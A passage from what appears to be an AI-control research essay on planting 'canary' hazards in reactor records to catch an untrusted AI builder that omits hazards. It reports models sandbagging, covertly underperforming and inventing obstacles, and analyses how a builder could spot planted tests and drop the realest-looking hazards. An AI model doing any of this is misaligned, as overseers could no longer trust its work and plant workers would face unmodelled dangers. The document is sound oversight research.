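The overseer can invent a hazard by adding an equation to the simulator, such as one for an extra reaction that releases heat. The overseer then knows the right answer exactly, but the sensor logs have to match it. If the simulator produced all the logs, any real hazard missing from the simulator would be missing from the logs too, and an honest builder couldn't find it. If the simulator produced only some of the batches, those might look too smooth beside the real ones. A better method is to run the simulator twice, with and without the invented reaction, and add the difference to the real readings. The overseer has to do this for every affected sensor, because extra heat would also change the pressure and the flow of cooling water. An invented reaction can also contradict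 chemistry that the builder knows, and an honest builder may then reasonably blame a faulty sensor.

Real hazards avoid that problem. *Chemical Manufacturing Incident*, a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes an almost ready-made example. In 1998 a dye reactor exploded at a Morton International plant in New Jersey and injured nine workers. The process ran at about 150 °C, and the dye began to decompose at 195 °C. Morton's researchers had identified the decomposition, but the safety information that the plant used to design the process omitted it. The plant's records showed abnormal temperatures in five of the first 25 batches, and in three of the six batches made after a move to larger reactors.

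In the earlier batches that the CSB describes, the temperature eventually came back within limits, so the logs probably never captured the decomposition. A careful reader could have inferred from them only that the main reaction sometimes produced heat faster than operators could remove it. It would therefore be reasonable to expect a builder given the logs without the researchers' memos to find the shortage of cooling, but unfair to expect it to work out the decomposition. The effect of the larger reactors is also uncertain. If size made no difference, at least three of the eight abnormal batches would still fall among the last six about 16% of the time by chance.

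Some real hazards may leave no trace in routine logs. CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) concerns a reactor in Kentucky that exploded in 2024 while making caramel colouring, killing two people. A vent valve had failed in the closed position, and the sugar ingredient decomposed faster than the cooling and relief systems could handle. The safety data sheets for the sugar did not warn of this. Investigators checked six other batches that were probably of the same product, and none had passed 149 °C or shown a high pressure at that stage. A builder that received only such logs and data sheets would have had little evidence of the hazard.

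The same investigation shows how an overseer could verify a real hazard. Laboratory staff heated the reactor's ingredients in a sealed vessel in small steps until the mixture began to heat itself. The largest release of heat started at 117 °C, well below the reactor's normal setting of 149 °C, and the pressure reached about 20 times the reactor's limit. Further tests showed that the sugar ingredient could react this way on its own. But the CSB could not determine why the valve had closed. A canary based on this accident should therefore test the sugar's behaviour in a closed vessel, which the laboratory measured, and leave out the cause of the valve failure.

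If a hazard is real rather than invented, the overseer can hide it from the builder but must tell the people who run the plant.

The third source is a company's or an insurer's private file of accidents and near misses, which can include hazards that few people would think to invent. *Can overcooling a reactor cause a runaway reaction?* (2018), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a published example from a British dye factory. Operators fed an acid into a reactor over about five hours, at between 30 and 40 °C. They had made hundreds of batches this way when, in 1996, one batch became too cold. The cold slowed the reaction and let unreacted acid build up, and the reactor exploded. A world model built on the assumption that cooler is always safer would misrepresent this hazard.

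The true behaviour is less certain here than in an invented case. According to AIChE, about 30% of the acid had probably accumulated unreacted, but simulations suggest that this might not have caused the explosion without another source of heat, such as a steam leak. An overseer could therefore safely score a model on whether cooling causes acid to accumulate, but not on whether the accumulation alone causes an explosion.

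### Whether the builder already knows the hazard

An incident that was unpublished when the overseer chose it could later be published and appear in the next builder's training data. ISHN's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board to Provide the Public with More Information* (2025) reports that the CSB had begun to release summaries of accidents reported to it since March 2020, starting with 26 of them.

The chemistry behind an unpublicised accident may also be public. OSHA's *CSB Study & Report* (2004), a slide from the US workplace safety regulator, summarises a study of 167 accidents involving reactive chemicals over 21 years. In more than 90% of them, the information needed to prevent the accident was documented and publicly available.

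The overseer can check for this with a closed-book test. A fresh copy of the builder receives a short description of the process, without the logs or the plant's documents, and lists the hazards it expects. If it names a canary in eight of ten attempts, capturing that canary later is weak evidence that the builder read the plant's records carefully. The test is less reliable when the copy doesn't name a canary, because a dishonest builder could leave out hazards it expects.

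Some familiar canaries should stay, however. If most real hazards are in the public literature, a set of entirely unfamiliar canaries will be harder than the hazards it represents. The overseer should aim for a similar mix of familiar and unfamiliar hazards, which again raises the difficulty of matching planted errors to unknown ones. In this example, the overseer invents 12 canaries, takes five real hazards from laboratory tests, and adapts three from unpublished incidents at other plants.

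Using several sources allows a rough comparison. Suppose the builder misses two of the five real hazards and none of the other 15 canaries. If all 20 were equally hard, both misses would fall among those five only about 5% of the time. The overseer would therefore have some reason to suspect that the other 15 were easier or that the builder had recognised them.

### Planting a hazard

One of the 12 invented canaries involves the cleaning agent. Operators rinse the reactor after every tenth batch, so about 90 of the 900 logged batches began with some residue. The overseer gives the simulator an equation in which the residue reacts with the catalyst above 95 °C and releases heat. Twelve of the 90 batches passed that temperature, and the overseer adds the simulated effect to their readings. The rinsing procedure and the purchase records mention the agent, but no document mentions the reaction.

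Before starting, the overseer records in the sealed list the equation, the altered readings and the test that will decide whether the builder has captured the canary.

In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) also had to make planted material fit its surroundings. Their benchmark, BACKDROP, gives AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps and plants hazards nearby. For example, a user asks the agent to set a particular password, and a friend's email suggests a different one. Across 16 models, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3% when all the planted hazards were present. The benchmark tests how agents act, so these rates don't predict how often a builder would omit a reaction. But its methods for checking planted hazards are useful here.

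Lia and Dipta filled in each hazard with names and amounts from the task's records, and planted it only once so that it wouldn't stand out. An overseer can likewise use the plant's real batch and sensor numbers. But planting a hazard only once doesn't work when the hazard is a pattern in the logs, because one odd batch is too little evidence.

### Checking that the hazard is a fair test

BACKDROP requires every planted hazard to meet four conditions. These need some adapting here, because a builder fails by leaving planted evidence out of its model rather than by acting on planted text, which is how an agent fails in BACKDROP.

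| Condition | In BACKDROP | For a canary in the reactor model |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | The agent can find the planted text with its tools | The builder's account can open every file that holds the evidence |
| Plausible | The agent has a reason to act on the text | The hazard makes sense in this plant, so a builder has a reason to include it |
| Wrong | Acting on it is a real violation | Leaving it out would let the verifier approve a dangerous controller |
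| Fair | The agent has the information it needs to decline | The records contain enough information to infer the hazard |

A canary can easily meet some of these conditions and fail others. Lia and Dipta discarded three designs for one hazard, none of which met more than two of the four conditions. The cleaning-agent reaction would fail the third condition if it warmed the reactor by only half a degree, because leaving it out of the model would be reasonable. It would fail the second if the plant stored the agent and the catalyst in separate buildings and never used them in the same vessel.

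Much of this checking can be automated. Lia and Dipta used a program to retrieve every planted message through the agent's own tools. They also ran a do-nothing agent on all 3,678 versions of their tasks to make sure it still failed. The overseer can do the equivalent with a deliberately poor world model that contains only the main reaction. If that model passes the test for the cleaning agent, the test can't detect that the cleaning agent was left out.

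To check that the test is fair, a chemist who knows the answer first tries to recover the reaction from the 12 batches with a simple statistical fit. Trusted builders who don't know the answer must also attempt the task, because in Aguilar Martín's patch field, a simple fit could recover the hidden region from samples in which a language model never found it.

*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) develops a second set of checks for robots. In one scene, a robot has to clear a desk. In the trap version, the object it removes is holding up something heavy, which then falls. Each trap has a hazard-free twin with the same objects about as far apart. In the desk scene's twin, the heavy object is beside the support rather than on top of it.

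Each set of scenes had to pass three checks. The trap had to stay stable for 30 seconds if the robot did nothing. The robot's action had to cause the accident in the trap but complete the task safely in the twin and in an ordinary scene. Finally, five volunteers all had to find the layout plausible. For the reactor, the overseer would run the altered simulator through a few hundred normal batches to check that nothing goes wrong without a trigger, then heat a batch with residue past 95 °C to check that the planted hazard causes an accident. Process engineers could judge plausibility, although their approval wouldn't show that an AI can't tell the simulator has been altered.

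### Twins that catch invented reactions

In Liu and colleagues' tests, five robot control systems and two systems with learned world models caused an accident in 78.6% to 92.9% of the traps, but in at most 1.4% of the twins. The twins looked about as unusual as the traps, so unusual layouts don't explain the failures.

Twins can also expose a builder that captures canaries by inventing reactions everywhere. The overseer adds a second cleaning agent that has similar paperwork and a similar place in the logs but causes no reaction. A good model predicts extra heat for the first agent and none for the second. The overseer should set a limit on failed twins in advance, as for missed canaries.

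If the overseer scored only canaries, a builder would have an incentive to be overcautious, which can reduce performance on ordinary tasks. Liu and colleagues trained a separate model to block dangerous actions, which cut accidents in the simulated traps by an average of 76 percentage points. But all five control systems also completed fewer ordinary tasks, with the largest fall from 95.7% to 86.4%.

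### Measuring honest misses

Suppose ten trusted builders each attempt the task with all 20 canaries in place, and they miss ten of the 200 chances to include one. The estimated honest miss rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 9%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the builders are copies of one model and may all miss the same canary. The overseer should replace any canary that most of them miss, then measure the rate again.

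All the canaries should be present during this trial. In BACKDROP, about 19% of the failures that Lia and Dipta recorded with all hazards present didn't appear when they planted the hazards one at a time. Twenty strange patterns in one set of logs might also obscure one another.

The overseer should record which files each builder opens. BACKDROP's agents saw the planted instructions from other people in 77% of runs on average, ranging from 50% for one of the weaker models to 98% for one of the stronger ones. Runs in which an agent never saw an instruction don't show that it resisted it. Similarly, a builder that never opened the rinsing records made a different mistake from one that read them and left the reaction out, although both produced incomplete plant models.

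That range also shows a weakness in using trusted builders. An overseer will often trust an older, weaker model more than the newest one, but the weaker model will probably overlook more files, which would make its miss rate too high a benchmark. If the untrusted builder would honestly miss only 1% of hazards but the overseer allows for 5%, the builder could deliberately omit some without exceeding that allowance.

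### Scoring the finished model

The overseer scores a canary by starting the world model in the hazardous state. For the cleaning agent, that state is a vessel at 100 °C with 1% residue, catalyst present and the cooling on. Suppose the altered simulator reaches a peak temperature of 131 °C. The overseer might accept any predicted range for the peak that contains 131 °C and is no more than 20 °C wide. Without a limit on the width, a builder could pass by predicting a range of 80 to 300 °C.

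Searching the model's code for the cleaning agent would be quicker but less reliable, because a builder can describe a hazard correctly in a comment and still leave it out of the equations. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap in the systems they tested, which were much better at answering questions, such as whether one object supported another, than at predicting the effects of the robot's actions.

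The scoring program needs its own test. Lia and Dipta scripted 21 runs with known outcomes, and their grading program classified all of them correctly. For each canary, the overseer could write three small models and check that the program accepts only the first: one with the right reaction, one without it, and one in which the reaction starts at the wrong temperature.

If the builder fails, the overseer shouldn't tell it which canaries it missed, and should use new ones to test the revised model. A builder that knew what it had missed could add those reactions and resubmit, and passing a second test with the same canaries would show only that it can follow a correction.

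### Removing the invented hazards

After scoring, the 12 invented hazards and the three borrowed from other plants must come out of the model, while the five real ones stay. The overseer adds any of the five that the builder missed, since their behaviour is already known.

If the builder fitted several quantities to the logs at once, the false heat from 12 batches could have slightly distorted its estimate of how well the cooling works, and deleting the reaction's code would not correct that estimate. Asking the builder to refit its model to the original logs would reveal which hazards were canaries, and might also change other parts of the model.

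A good design avoids some of this trouble by tying each invented hazard to something the overseer can set to zero. If the invented reaction needs residue from the cleaning agent, setting the residue to zero switches the reaction off without any editing. A trusted program can then refit the numerical values to the original logs while leaving the builder's equations unchanged. The overseer compares the model's predictions before and after these changes for hundreds of states without residue, and investigates any large difference. The verifier must produce its proofs from the cleaned model, because a proof from the earlier version might depend on a reaction that doesn't exist.

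### What a clean pass proves

Suppose the canaries are exchangeable with the real hazards, so that the builder treats both alike, and that it omits each hazard independently with probability f. It then includes all k canaries with probability (1 − f)ᵏ and omits at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With 20 canaries and an omission rate of 10%, the probability of at least one omission is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

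If the builder captures all 20 canaries, the overseer can use the same formula to put an upper bound on its omission rate. Setting (1 − f)²⁰ equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of f = 13.9%, because a builder with a higher omission rate would have had less than a 5% chance of capturing them all. As with Pfleeger's confidence figure, the 95% is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound.

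| Canaries | Chance of at least one miss if f = 1% | If f = 5% | If f = 10% | Upper bound on f if the builder captures all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% | 13.9% |
| 59 | 45% | 95% | 99.8% | 5% |
| 299 | 95% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | 1% |

These bounds are looser than a perfect score might suggest. If the plant has 40 real hazards, an omission rate of 13.9% would mean five or six are missing. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 canaries, and lowering it to 1% takes 299, far more than anyone could hide in the records of one reactor. The same kind of bound applies to the scoring program, whose 21 correct classifications in BACKDROP are compatible with an error rate of up to 13%.

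Unlike Mills's estimate, this calculation doesn't estimate how many hazards are missing. It also doesn't distinguish deliberate omissions from honest ones, and it fails if the builder can recognise even some of the canaries.

### Allowing for honest mistakes

A rule that rejects any model with a missing canary would reject most models from honest builders. An honest builder who misses 5% of canaries on average has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of capturing all 20, so 64% of honest builders would miss at least one. The overseer therefore has to allow some misses, which makes a dishonest builder harder to catch.

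The table compares an honest builder with one whose total miss rate is 20%. A builder that misses 5% of hazards by mistake would have to deliberately omit about 16% of the rest to reach that rate.

| Reject a model that misses at least | Honest builders rejected | Builders with a 20% miss rate rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 64% | 99% |
| 2 of 20 | 26% | 93% |
| 3 of 20 | 7.5% | 79% |
| 4 of 20 | 1.6% | 59% |
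| 5 of 20 | 0.3% | 37% |

Rejecting at four or more misses looks like a reasonable compromise if a false alarm has serious consequences, but a worse builder, with a 20% miss rate, still has a 41% chance of passing. If it can resubmit, it would pass at least once in three independent attempts about 80% of the time, so the overseer should count all of a builder's attempts together.

More canaries help considerably. If the overseer used 60 canaries and rejected any builder that missed eight or more, it would reject about 1% of honest builders and 93% of builders with a 20% miss rate. The overseer could reach 60 by pooling the results of three projects by the same builder, with 20 canaries in each.

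These figures depend on the honest miss rate. If it were 9% instead of 5%, which the trial with ten trusted builders can't rule out, the four-miss rule would reject about 10% of honest builders. The figures also depend on misses being independent. Suppose the evidence for five canaries is in one folder, and an honest builder has a 5% chance of overlooking that folder. The false alarm rate would then be at least 5%, because overlooking the folder would be enough to fail. Spreading the evidence across many files reduces this problem.

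### A builder that leaves out one hazard

So far we have assumed, for convenience, that the dishonest builder omits a fixed share of everything. A capable builder probably wouldn't behave this way, because one omission may be enough to get a dangerous plan approved.

Suppose there are 40 real hazards and ten canaries, and the builder makes no honest mistakes but drops exactly one of the 50 at random. The overseer has a 20% chance of catching the omission, because ten of the 50 hazards are canaries. With 40 canaries the chance would be 50%, and a 95% chance would require 760 canaries.

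Even the 20% overstates the protection. If the builder omits a real hazard, all ten canaries are still present and the model passes, so the test accepts every model with a dangerous gap. It rejects a model only when the builder has omitted a canary, and that model still contains every real hazard and would have been safe once the overseer removed the canaries.

A rejection is still useful because it is evidence about a builder that may write many other models. Over ten such projects, the chance of catching the builder at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. On average, though, four models that each omit a real hazard would pass before the first rejection. Honest mistakes weaken the evidence further. At a 5% honest miss rate, 40% of honest builders would miss at least one of ten canaries, compared with 52% of builders that also drop one item at random. The overseer could therefore learn very little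 from a single missing canary about whether the builder was honest.

A builder that omits one particular real hazard is even harder to catch. If it always leaves out the decomposition and models everything else as well as it can, it misses canaries as often as an honest builder does. Under the four-miss rule with 20 canaries, the overseer would reject it 1.6% of the time, by accident. Adding canaries of the same general kind doesn't help, because the builder has no reason to omit any of them.

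The overseer therefore needs canaries that would also block what the builder wants. For a controller that runs the reactor hot, these could be three more reactions that make high temperatures unsafe. As long as the builder can't tell them from the decomposition, it would have to leave out all four reactions to get the controller approved. The overseer should score these three canaries as a separate group, since three misses wouldn't trigger the four-miss rule. If honest misses are independent and occur 5% of the time, an honest builder would miss all three once in 8,000 attempts. But if the builder wants to save cooling water or hide a pump fault instead, it can model all three correctly and leave out something else.

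## Whether AI models can recognise planted hazards

The detection rates in the reactor example hold only if canaries and real hazards are exchangeable. Houston's analysts recognised about 6% of their blind tests, and an AI model can compare 300 documents more thoroughly than a busy analyst.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers have mostly studied whether a model can tell an evaluator's whole scenario from real use. An overseer needs to know more specifically whether a builder reading a plant's documents can pick out the few hazards that somebody added. No study seems to have measured that, so the evidence has to come from related problems. AI control research, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, relies on honeypots and faces the same difficulty in making planted material realistic.

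### How well models tell tests from real use

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts of AI models at work for *EvalDetectBench*. In 413 of them the model was taking an evaluation, and in the other 333 somebody was using it for coding or ordinary conversation. Twelve models acted as judges. For each transcript, a judge answered up to five short questions, from a list of 20, about where the transcript came from. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. One question is whether the person making the request already seems to know what a good response would look like. An overseer who plants a canary does know, and might reveal this by making the evidence slightly too complete.

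The main result is each judge's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen evaluation higher than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The judges' AUROCs ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each family of closed models (those with private weights), the newest model had the highest AUROC. OpenAI's models rose from 0.78 to 0.83, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87 and Anthropic's from 0.76 to 0.89, although Anthropic's figures partly compare a small model with a large one. Four open-weight models had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81.

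More capable models have come out since, so 0.89 is unlikely to be the upper limit. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a post from early December 2026, also reports that as models become more capable, they get better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to test them. Newer models may therefore recognise that an environment is artificial when earlier models did not. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their US counterparts.

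An invented reaction in a reactor's sensor logs is synthetic data, and any mismatch between temperature and pressure would be an inconsistency of the kind OpenAI describes. An overseer who finds that one builder can't recognise a set of canaries would therefore have to test those canaries again on the next model.

### Recognising the writer instead of the test

Judges can also get a high AUROC without recognising tests. If a judge's own model produced all the evaluation transcripts, while other models produced most of the transcripts of real use, the judge could do well just by detecting differences in writing style.

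To measure this effect, Li and colleagues took transcripts of real use from six models and had all six models judge them. Since none of the transcripts came from an evaluation, the scores shouldn't have depended on which model produced them. But transcripts from Claude Opus averaged 0.41, compared with 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. Which model produced a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, enough to change how the judges ranked. The effect remained when Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in each conversation with new ones written by the judge. They traced it mainly to writing style, not to differences in what users had asked for. They also propose a statistical correction, but the range from 0.76 to 0.89 comes from uncorrected scores.

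This confound is a problem for anyone comparing models and would be a more serious one for an overseer. If engineers wrote the plant's documents over 20 years and a language model wrote the page about the cleaning agent last week, a builder could find the canary by its style, without thinking about tests. The overseer could have a trusted model rewrite every document, real and planted, in the same style. This would remove one clue, but someone would have to check that the rewriting hadn't also removed the evidence for real hazards.

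The scores also show how often models mistake real use for a test. A score of 0.60 means that judges answered most of the questions about Gemini's transcripts wrongly. Such mistakes would limit a dishonest builder too. If it suspected that half of the plant's real hazards were planted, it would feel safe omitting fewer of them.

### Noticing a test and acting on it

EvalDetectBench measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would wonder about this unprompted or behave differently if it did. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it otherwise. This is reasonable if the model answers honestly, but they acknowledge that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested whether models do. A dishonest builder could sandbag (deliberately perform below its ability) on these questions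 too, and its score would then be too low to serve as an upper bound.

Awareness of a test doesn't always improve behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in a safety evaluation and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluation. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the evaluation tested whether coding agents respect warnings, and their success rates were 10 to 37 percentage points lower than in real use. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of evaluation cases and 5% to 24% of real ones.

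The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than their awareness of being tested. Infobae reports that attempts succeeded 61% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 23% of the time when it thought it was supposed to resist malicious instructions. In a further experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate, while telling it the correct purpose raised the rate substantially and telling it an incorrect one lowered it substantially. The comparison between tests and real use is less certain than this experiment, because the researchers could only roughly match the two kinds of situation.

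A builder could make a similar mistake. If it noticed that 12 batches had an odd temperature pattern, it might decide the overseer was testing whether corrupted data would fool it, and leave the pattern out. So a recognisable canary can make an honest builder look worse than it is, as well as making a dishonest one look better.

Other evidence suggests that some models behave better when they think they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of evaluation led to more covert misbehaviour, and adding awareness led to less. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a honeypot task with an illegitimate shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part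 of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

Fable 5.2 took almost no shortcuts in most of the other honeypots, but it cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws that nobody had planted. An overseer should worry about an AI that resists planted temptations and gives in to genuine ones. The evidence for this pattern is thin, though. It comes from a couple of days' work and a single task with unplanned flaws, and peralice later withdrew the post's original title, which had called the model paranoid.

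### Hazards planted in a robot's surroundings

The closest evidence on planted hazards comes from *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a test of robot controllers that gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard. In one of the 11 tasks, an operator asks the robot to make up the afternoon's buffer solution. The laboratory's records show that the two bottles it would mix contain bleach and hydrochloric acid, which together release chlorine gas. As with the evidence for the cleaning agent's reaction, the clue is always in the other material the model receives, not in the instruction. Each task has six versions, ranging from one question in a chat to step-by-step control of a simulated robot arm.

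In early versions of SayDo, models that met the hazard immediately often suspected a test. Alt therefore placed one or two ordinary tasks first, such as running a tap or rinsing a measuring cylinder, so that the hazard seemed to arise during a normal shift. In the final version, the models' visible reasoning showed suspicion in 19% of the hazardous episodes where they answered in one go, and in 6% of closed-loop episodes, where a model gives one command at a time and sees the result. Without comparable figures for the early versions, it is hard to know how much the ordinary tasks helped. The result still supports giving the builder a whole plant to model, with canaries scattered through it, instead of a short assignment about a dangerous reaction.

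DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, was responsible for most of the suspicion. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed awareness of a test and in 39% of the others. Much of this gap comes from differences between the six versions of the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that awareness made the model behave better. When DeepSeek had to say what an imagined robot should do, it suspected a test in 61% of episodes and was unsafe in only 2%. In the simulator, it suspected a test in 29% and was unsafe in 80%.

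Alt's counts suggest that if suspicion had made no difference within any version, DeepSeek would still have been unsafe in about 28% of the suspicious episodes and 37% of the others. Suspicion therefore doesn't explain roughly nine of the 15 points. Alt also finds that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode DeepSeek concluded that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the right answer, then reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and mixed the bleach with the acid.

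SayDo also includes harmless versions of each scene, in which the bottle might contain an ordinary laboratory chemical instead of bleach. DeepSeek suspected a test in 31% of these, compared with 39% of the hazardous episodes. Using its suspicion as a yes-or-no signal to separate hazardous scenes from harmless ones would give an AUROC of only 0.54, so most of its suspicion was evidently about the scene in general. But when DeepSeek had to write a full plan in advance, it suspected a test in 57% of hazardous episodes and 22% of harmless ones, for an AUROC of 0.68. A hazard can therefore make a scene look like a test in some circumstances. These figures don't show whether a model can separate planted hazards from real ones, because Alt designed all of the scenes.

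### What a reasoning trace can miss

A reasoning trace is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. SayDo's measure of suspicion relies on these traces, but of the six models, Alt had complete traces only from the open-weight ones. Alt had summaries from Claude Fable 5.2 and very little from the GPT models. GPT-6 Astra returned reasoning in only 75 of its 640 hazardous episodes. The summaries from Fable 5.2 showed no suspicion in 603 hazardous episodes, but a summary could leave out a passing doubt. A second classifier, from a different developer, gave similar results for all the models. This makes it less likely that the first classifier misread the traces, but neither classifier can detect thoughts that the traces leave out.

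Even a complete reasoning trace may omit what a model has noticed or decided. Li and colleagues point out that models without a reasoning step mention evaluation in under 1% of cases, yet don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of it. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI report on sessions in which Astra invented obstacles and abandoned working solutions. In most of these sessions, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform.

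Some evidence suggests that models can't easily edit their reasoning traces on purpose. Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, describes an OpenAI-led study that asked 13 models to change how they reasoned, for example by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded between 0.1% and about 15% of the time. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.2. These results make deliberate concealment less likely in the tested models, but a model could still suspect that a hazard was planted without the suspicion ever appearing in its trace.

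An overseer should therefore use traces mainly to find bad canaries. If a builder writes that the cleaning agent's batches look simulated, the overseer learns that the canary is recognisable and perhaps why. If the builder doesn't say this, that is only weak evidence that the canary looks real.

### Building a more convincing test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has tried to make its evaluations harder for models to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working as research assistants would sabotage safety research. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's commands. In its basic form, Petri often produced suspiciously convenient tools and results that looked fake. The researchers therefore copied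 the tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and the way it sends requests.

The researchers then compared the new simulation with real use. They took records of the institute's staff working with Claude Code, had a language model summarise each task, and ran the same tasks in the simulation. Three Claude models each saw pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and chose which was more likely to be from an evaluation. The best model was right 62% of the time, and the other two did worse than chance. The confound that Li and colleagues describe could have affected this result, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real transcripts, while each judge produced its own simulated ones.

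The models still recognised the scenarios that offered an opportunity for sabotage, and their reasoning often mentioned how sensitive and high-stakes the situations were. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, such as a fake-looking file. A better simulation reduces only the suspicion caused by the environment. They argue that suspicion caused by the task does little harm if the model faces the same tasks in real use, since it would be just as suspicious there.

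That argument is encouraging for canaries, because the builder encounters them in the same job as the real hazards. It could be certain that the overseer has planted something and still not know what. But an individual hazard can also look planted. For example, a violent reaction involving a cleaning agent may seem more like a tester's invention than a slowly corroding valve does.

Planted evidence also has to meet a higher standard than a simulation. Everything in a simulated office can be artificial in the same way, but an altered temperature reading sits among thousands of real ones from the same sensor. The builder can compare them directly, which a judge reading one transcript at a time can't do, so it is unclear whether canaries would be easier or harder to recognise than whole tests.

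### Detection when canaries are partly recognisable

Suppose the builder scores every hazard on how real it looks. Suppose also that the scores of planted and real hazards are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the average for real hazards is higher by d. The AUROC for telling them apart is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x.

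The builder sets a cut-off for how real a hazard looks and omits every hazard above it, including 10% of the real ones. The cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the average for real hazards, and therefore d + 1.28 above the average for canaries. The builder omits each canary with probability 1 − Φ(d + 1.28). With 20 canaries and no honest mistakes, the overseer finds at least one missing with probability 1 − Φ(d + 1.28)²⁰.

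For an AUROC of 0.76, d is about 1, so the builder has about a 1.1% chance of omitting each canary. The chance that at least one of 20 canaries is missing is about 20%, compared with 88% for exchangeable canaries.

| AUROC for telling canaries from real hazards | Chance that the builder omits a given canary | Chance that at least one of 20 is missing | Canaries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
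| 0.50 | 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 0.55 | 7.2% | 78% | 40 |
| 0.62 | 4.3% | 59% | 68 |
| 0.70 | 2.2% | 35% | 138 |
| 0.76 | 1.1% | 20% | 264 |
| 0.89 | 0.13% | 2.5% | about 2,300 |

The values of 0.76 and 0.89 come from EvalDetectBench, where they measure how well models separate whole transcripts. Nobody seems to have published an AUROC for separating canaries from real hazards, so these rows are illustrations, not forecasts. The 0.62 row is also an illustration. It matches the best result in the UK comparison, since the share of correct choices between two items estimates the AUROC.

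The table shows that a builder can do a lot of damage without being very good at recognising canaries. At an AUROC of 0.76, it would wrongly judge a canary to look more real than a real hazard in about one comparison in four. But it only has to choose a few hazards to omit that look especially real, and canaries rarely get such high scores.

Honest mistakes make detection even harder. Under the four-miss rule, an honest builder with a 5% miss rate fails 1.6% of the time. A builder with the same miss rate that also deliberately omits 10% of real hazards in this way fails 33% of the time when canaries are exchangeable. It fails 3% of the time at an AUROC of 0.76 and 1.7% of the time at 0.89, which is almost the honest builder's rate.

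Recognising planted hazards would also weaken the three canaries that, like the decomposition, make it unsafe to run the reactor hot. Suppose the builder knows that only one of these four reactions is real and omits the one that looks most real. If it can't tell them apart, it omits the real one 25% of the time. This rises to 55% if it can tell real reactions from planted ones with an AUROC of 0.76, and to 76% with an AUROC of 0.89.

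The normal distribution is a convenient assumption, and real scores may not follow it. If a few canaries were perfect imitations and the rest were obvious, the average AUROC might be high while the perfect ones still caught some omissions. Another assumption is that the builder doesn't mind which hazards it omits. A builder that needs to hide a particular hazard has to take the risk even if that hazard looks planted.

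### Using real hazards as canaries

Using only real hazards as canaries would avoid synthetic data, and AI companies use a similar approach to test models' behaviour. For the paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI removed identifying details from real conversations and had a new model continue them. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has based some test scenarios on real internal transcripts.

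A test built from real material can still look artificial. OpenAI warns that even when a task comes from real use, inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that the environment is artificial. Likewise, an overseer who copies a real incident from another plant still has to fit it into this plant's records, and the builder might notice where the two don't match.

However, real events can also look suspicious. According to a reply in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating*, an online discussion of the OpenAI paper, tool errors and unexpectedly edited files make models suspect a test in both real and simulated use. A reactor's real records contain readings from broken sensors and mistyped batch numbers, which make it harder for a builder to treat every oddity as a sign of a canary.

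The overseer also needs canaries that are real hazards the builder wouldn't expect it to know. A dishonest builder could work out which real hazards a competent chemist would already have tested, include all of those, and leave out one that can be found only by combining three separate logs. The overseer therefore can't assume that the builder treats known and unknown hazards alike, even though both are real.

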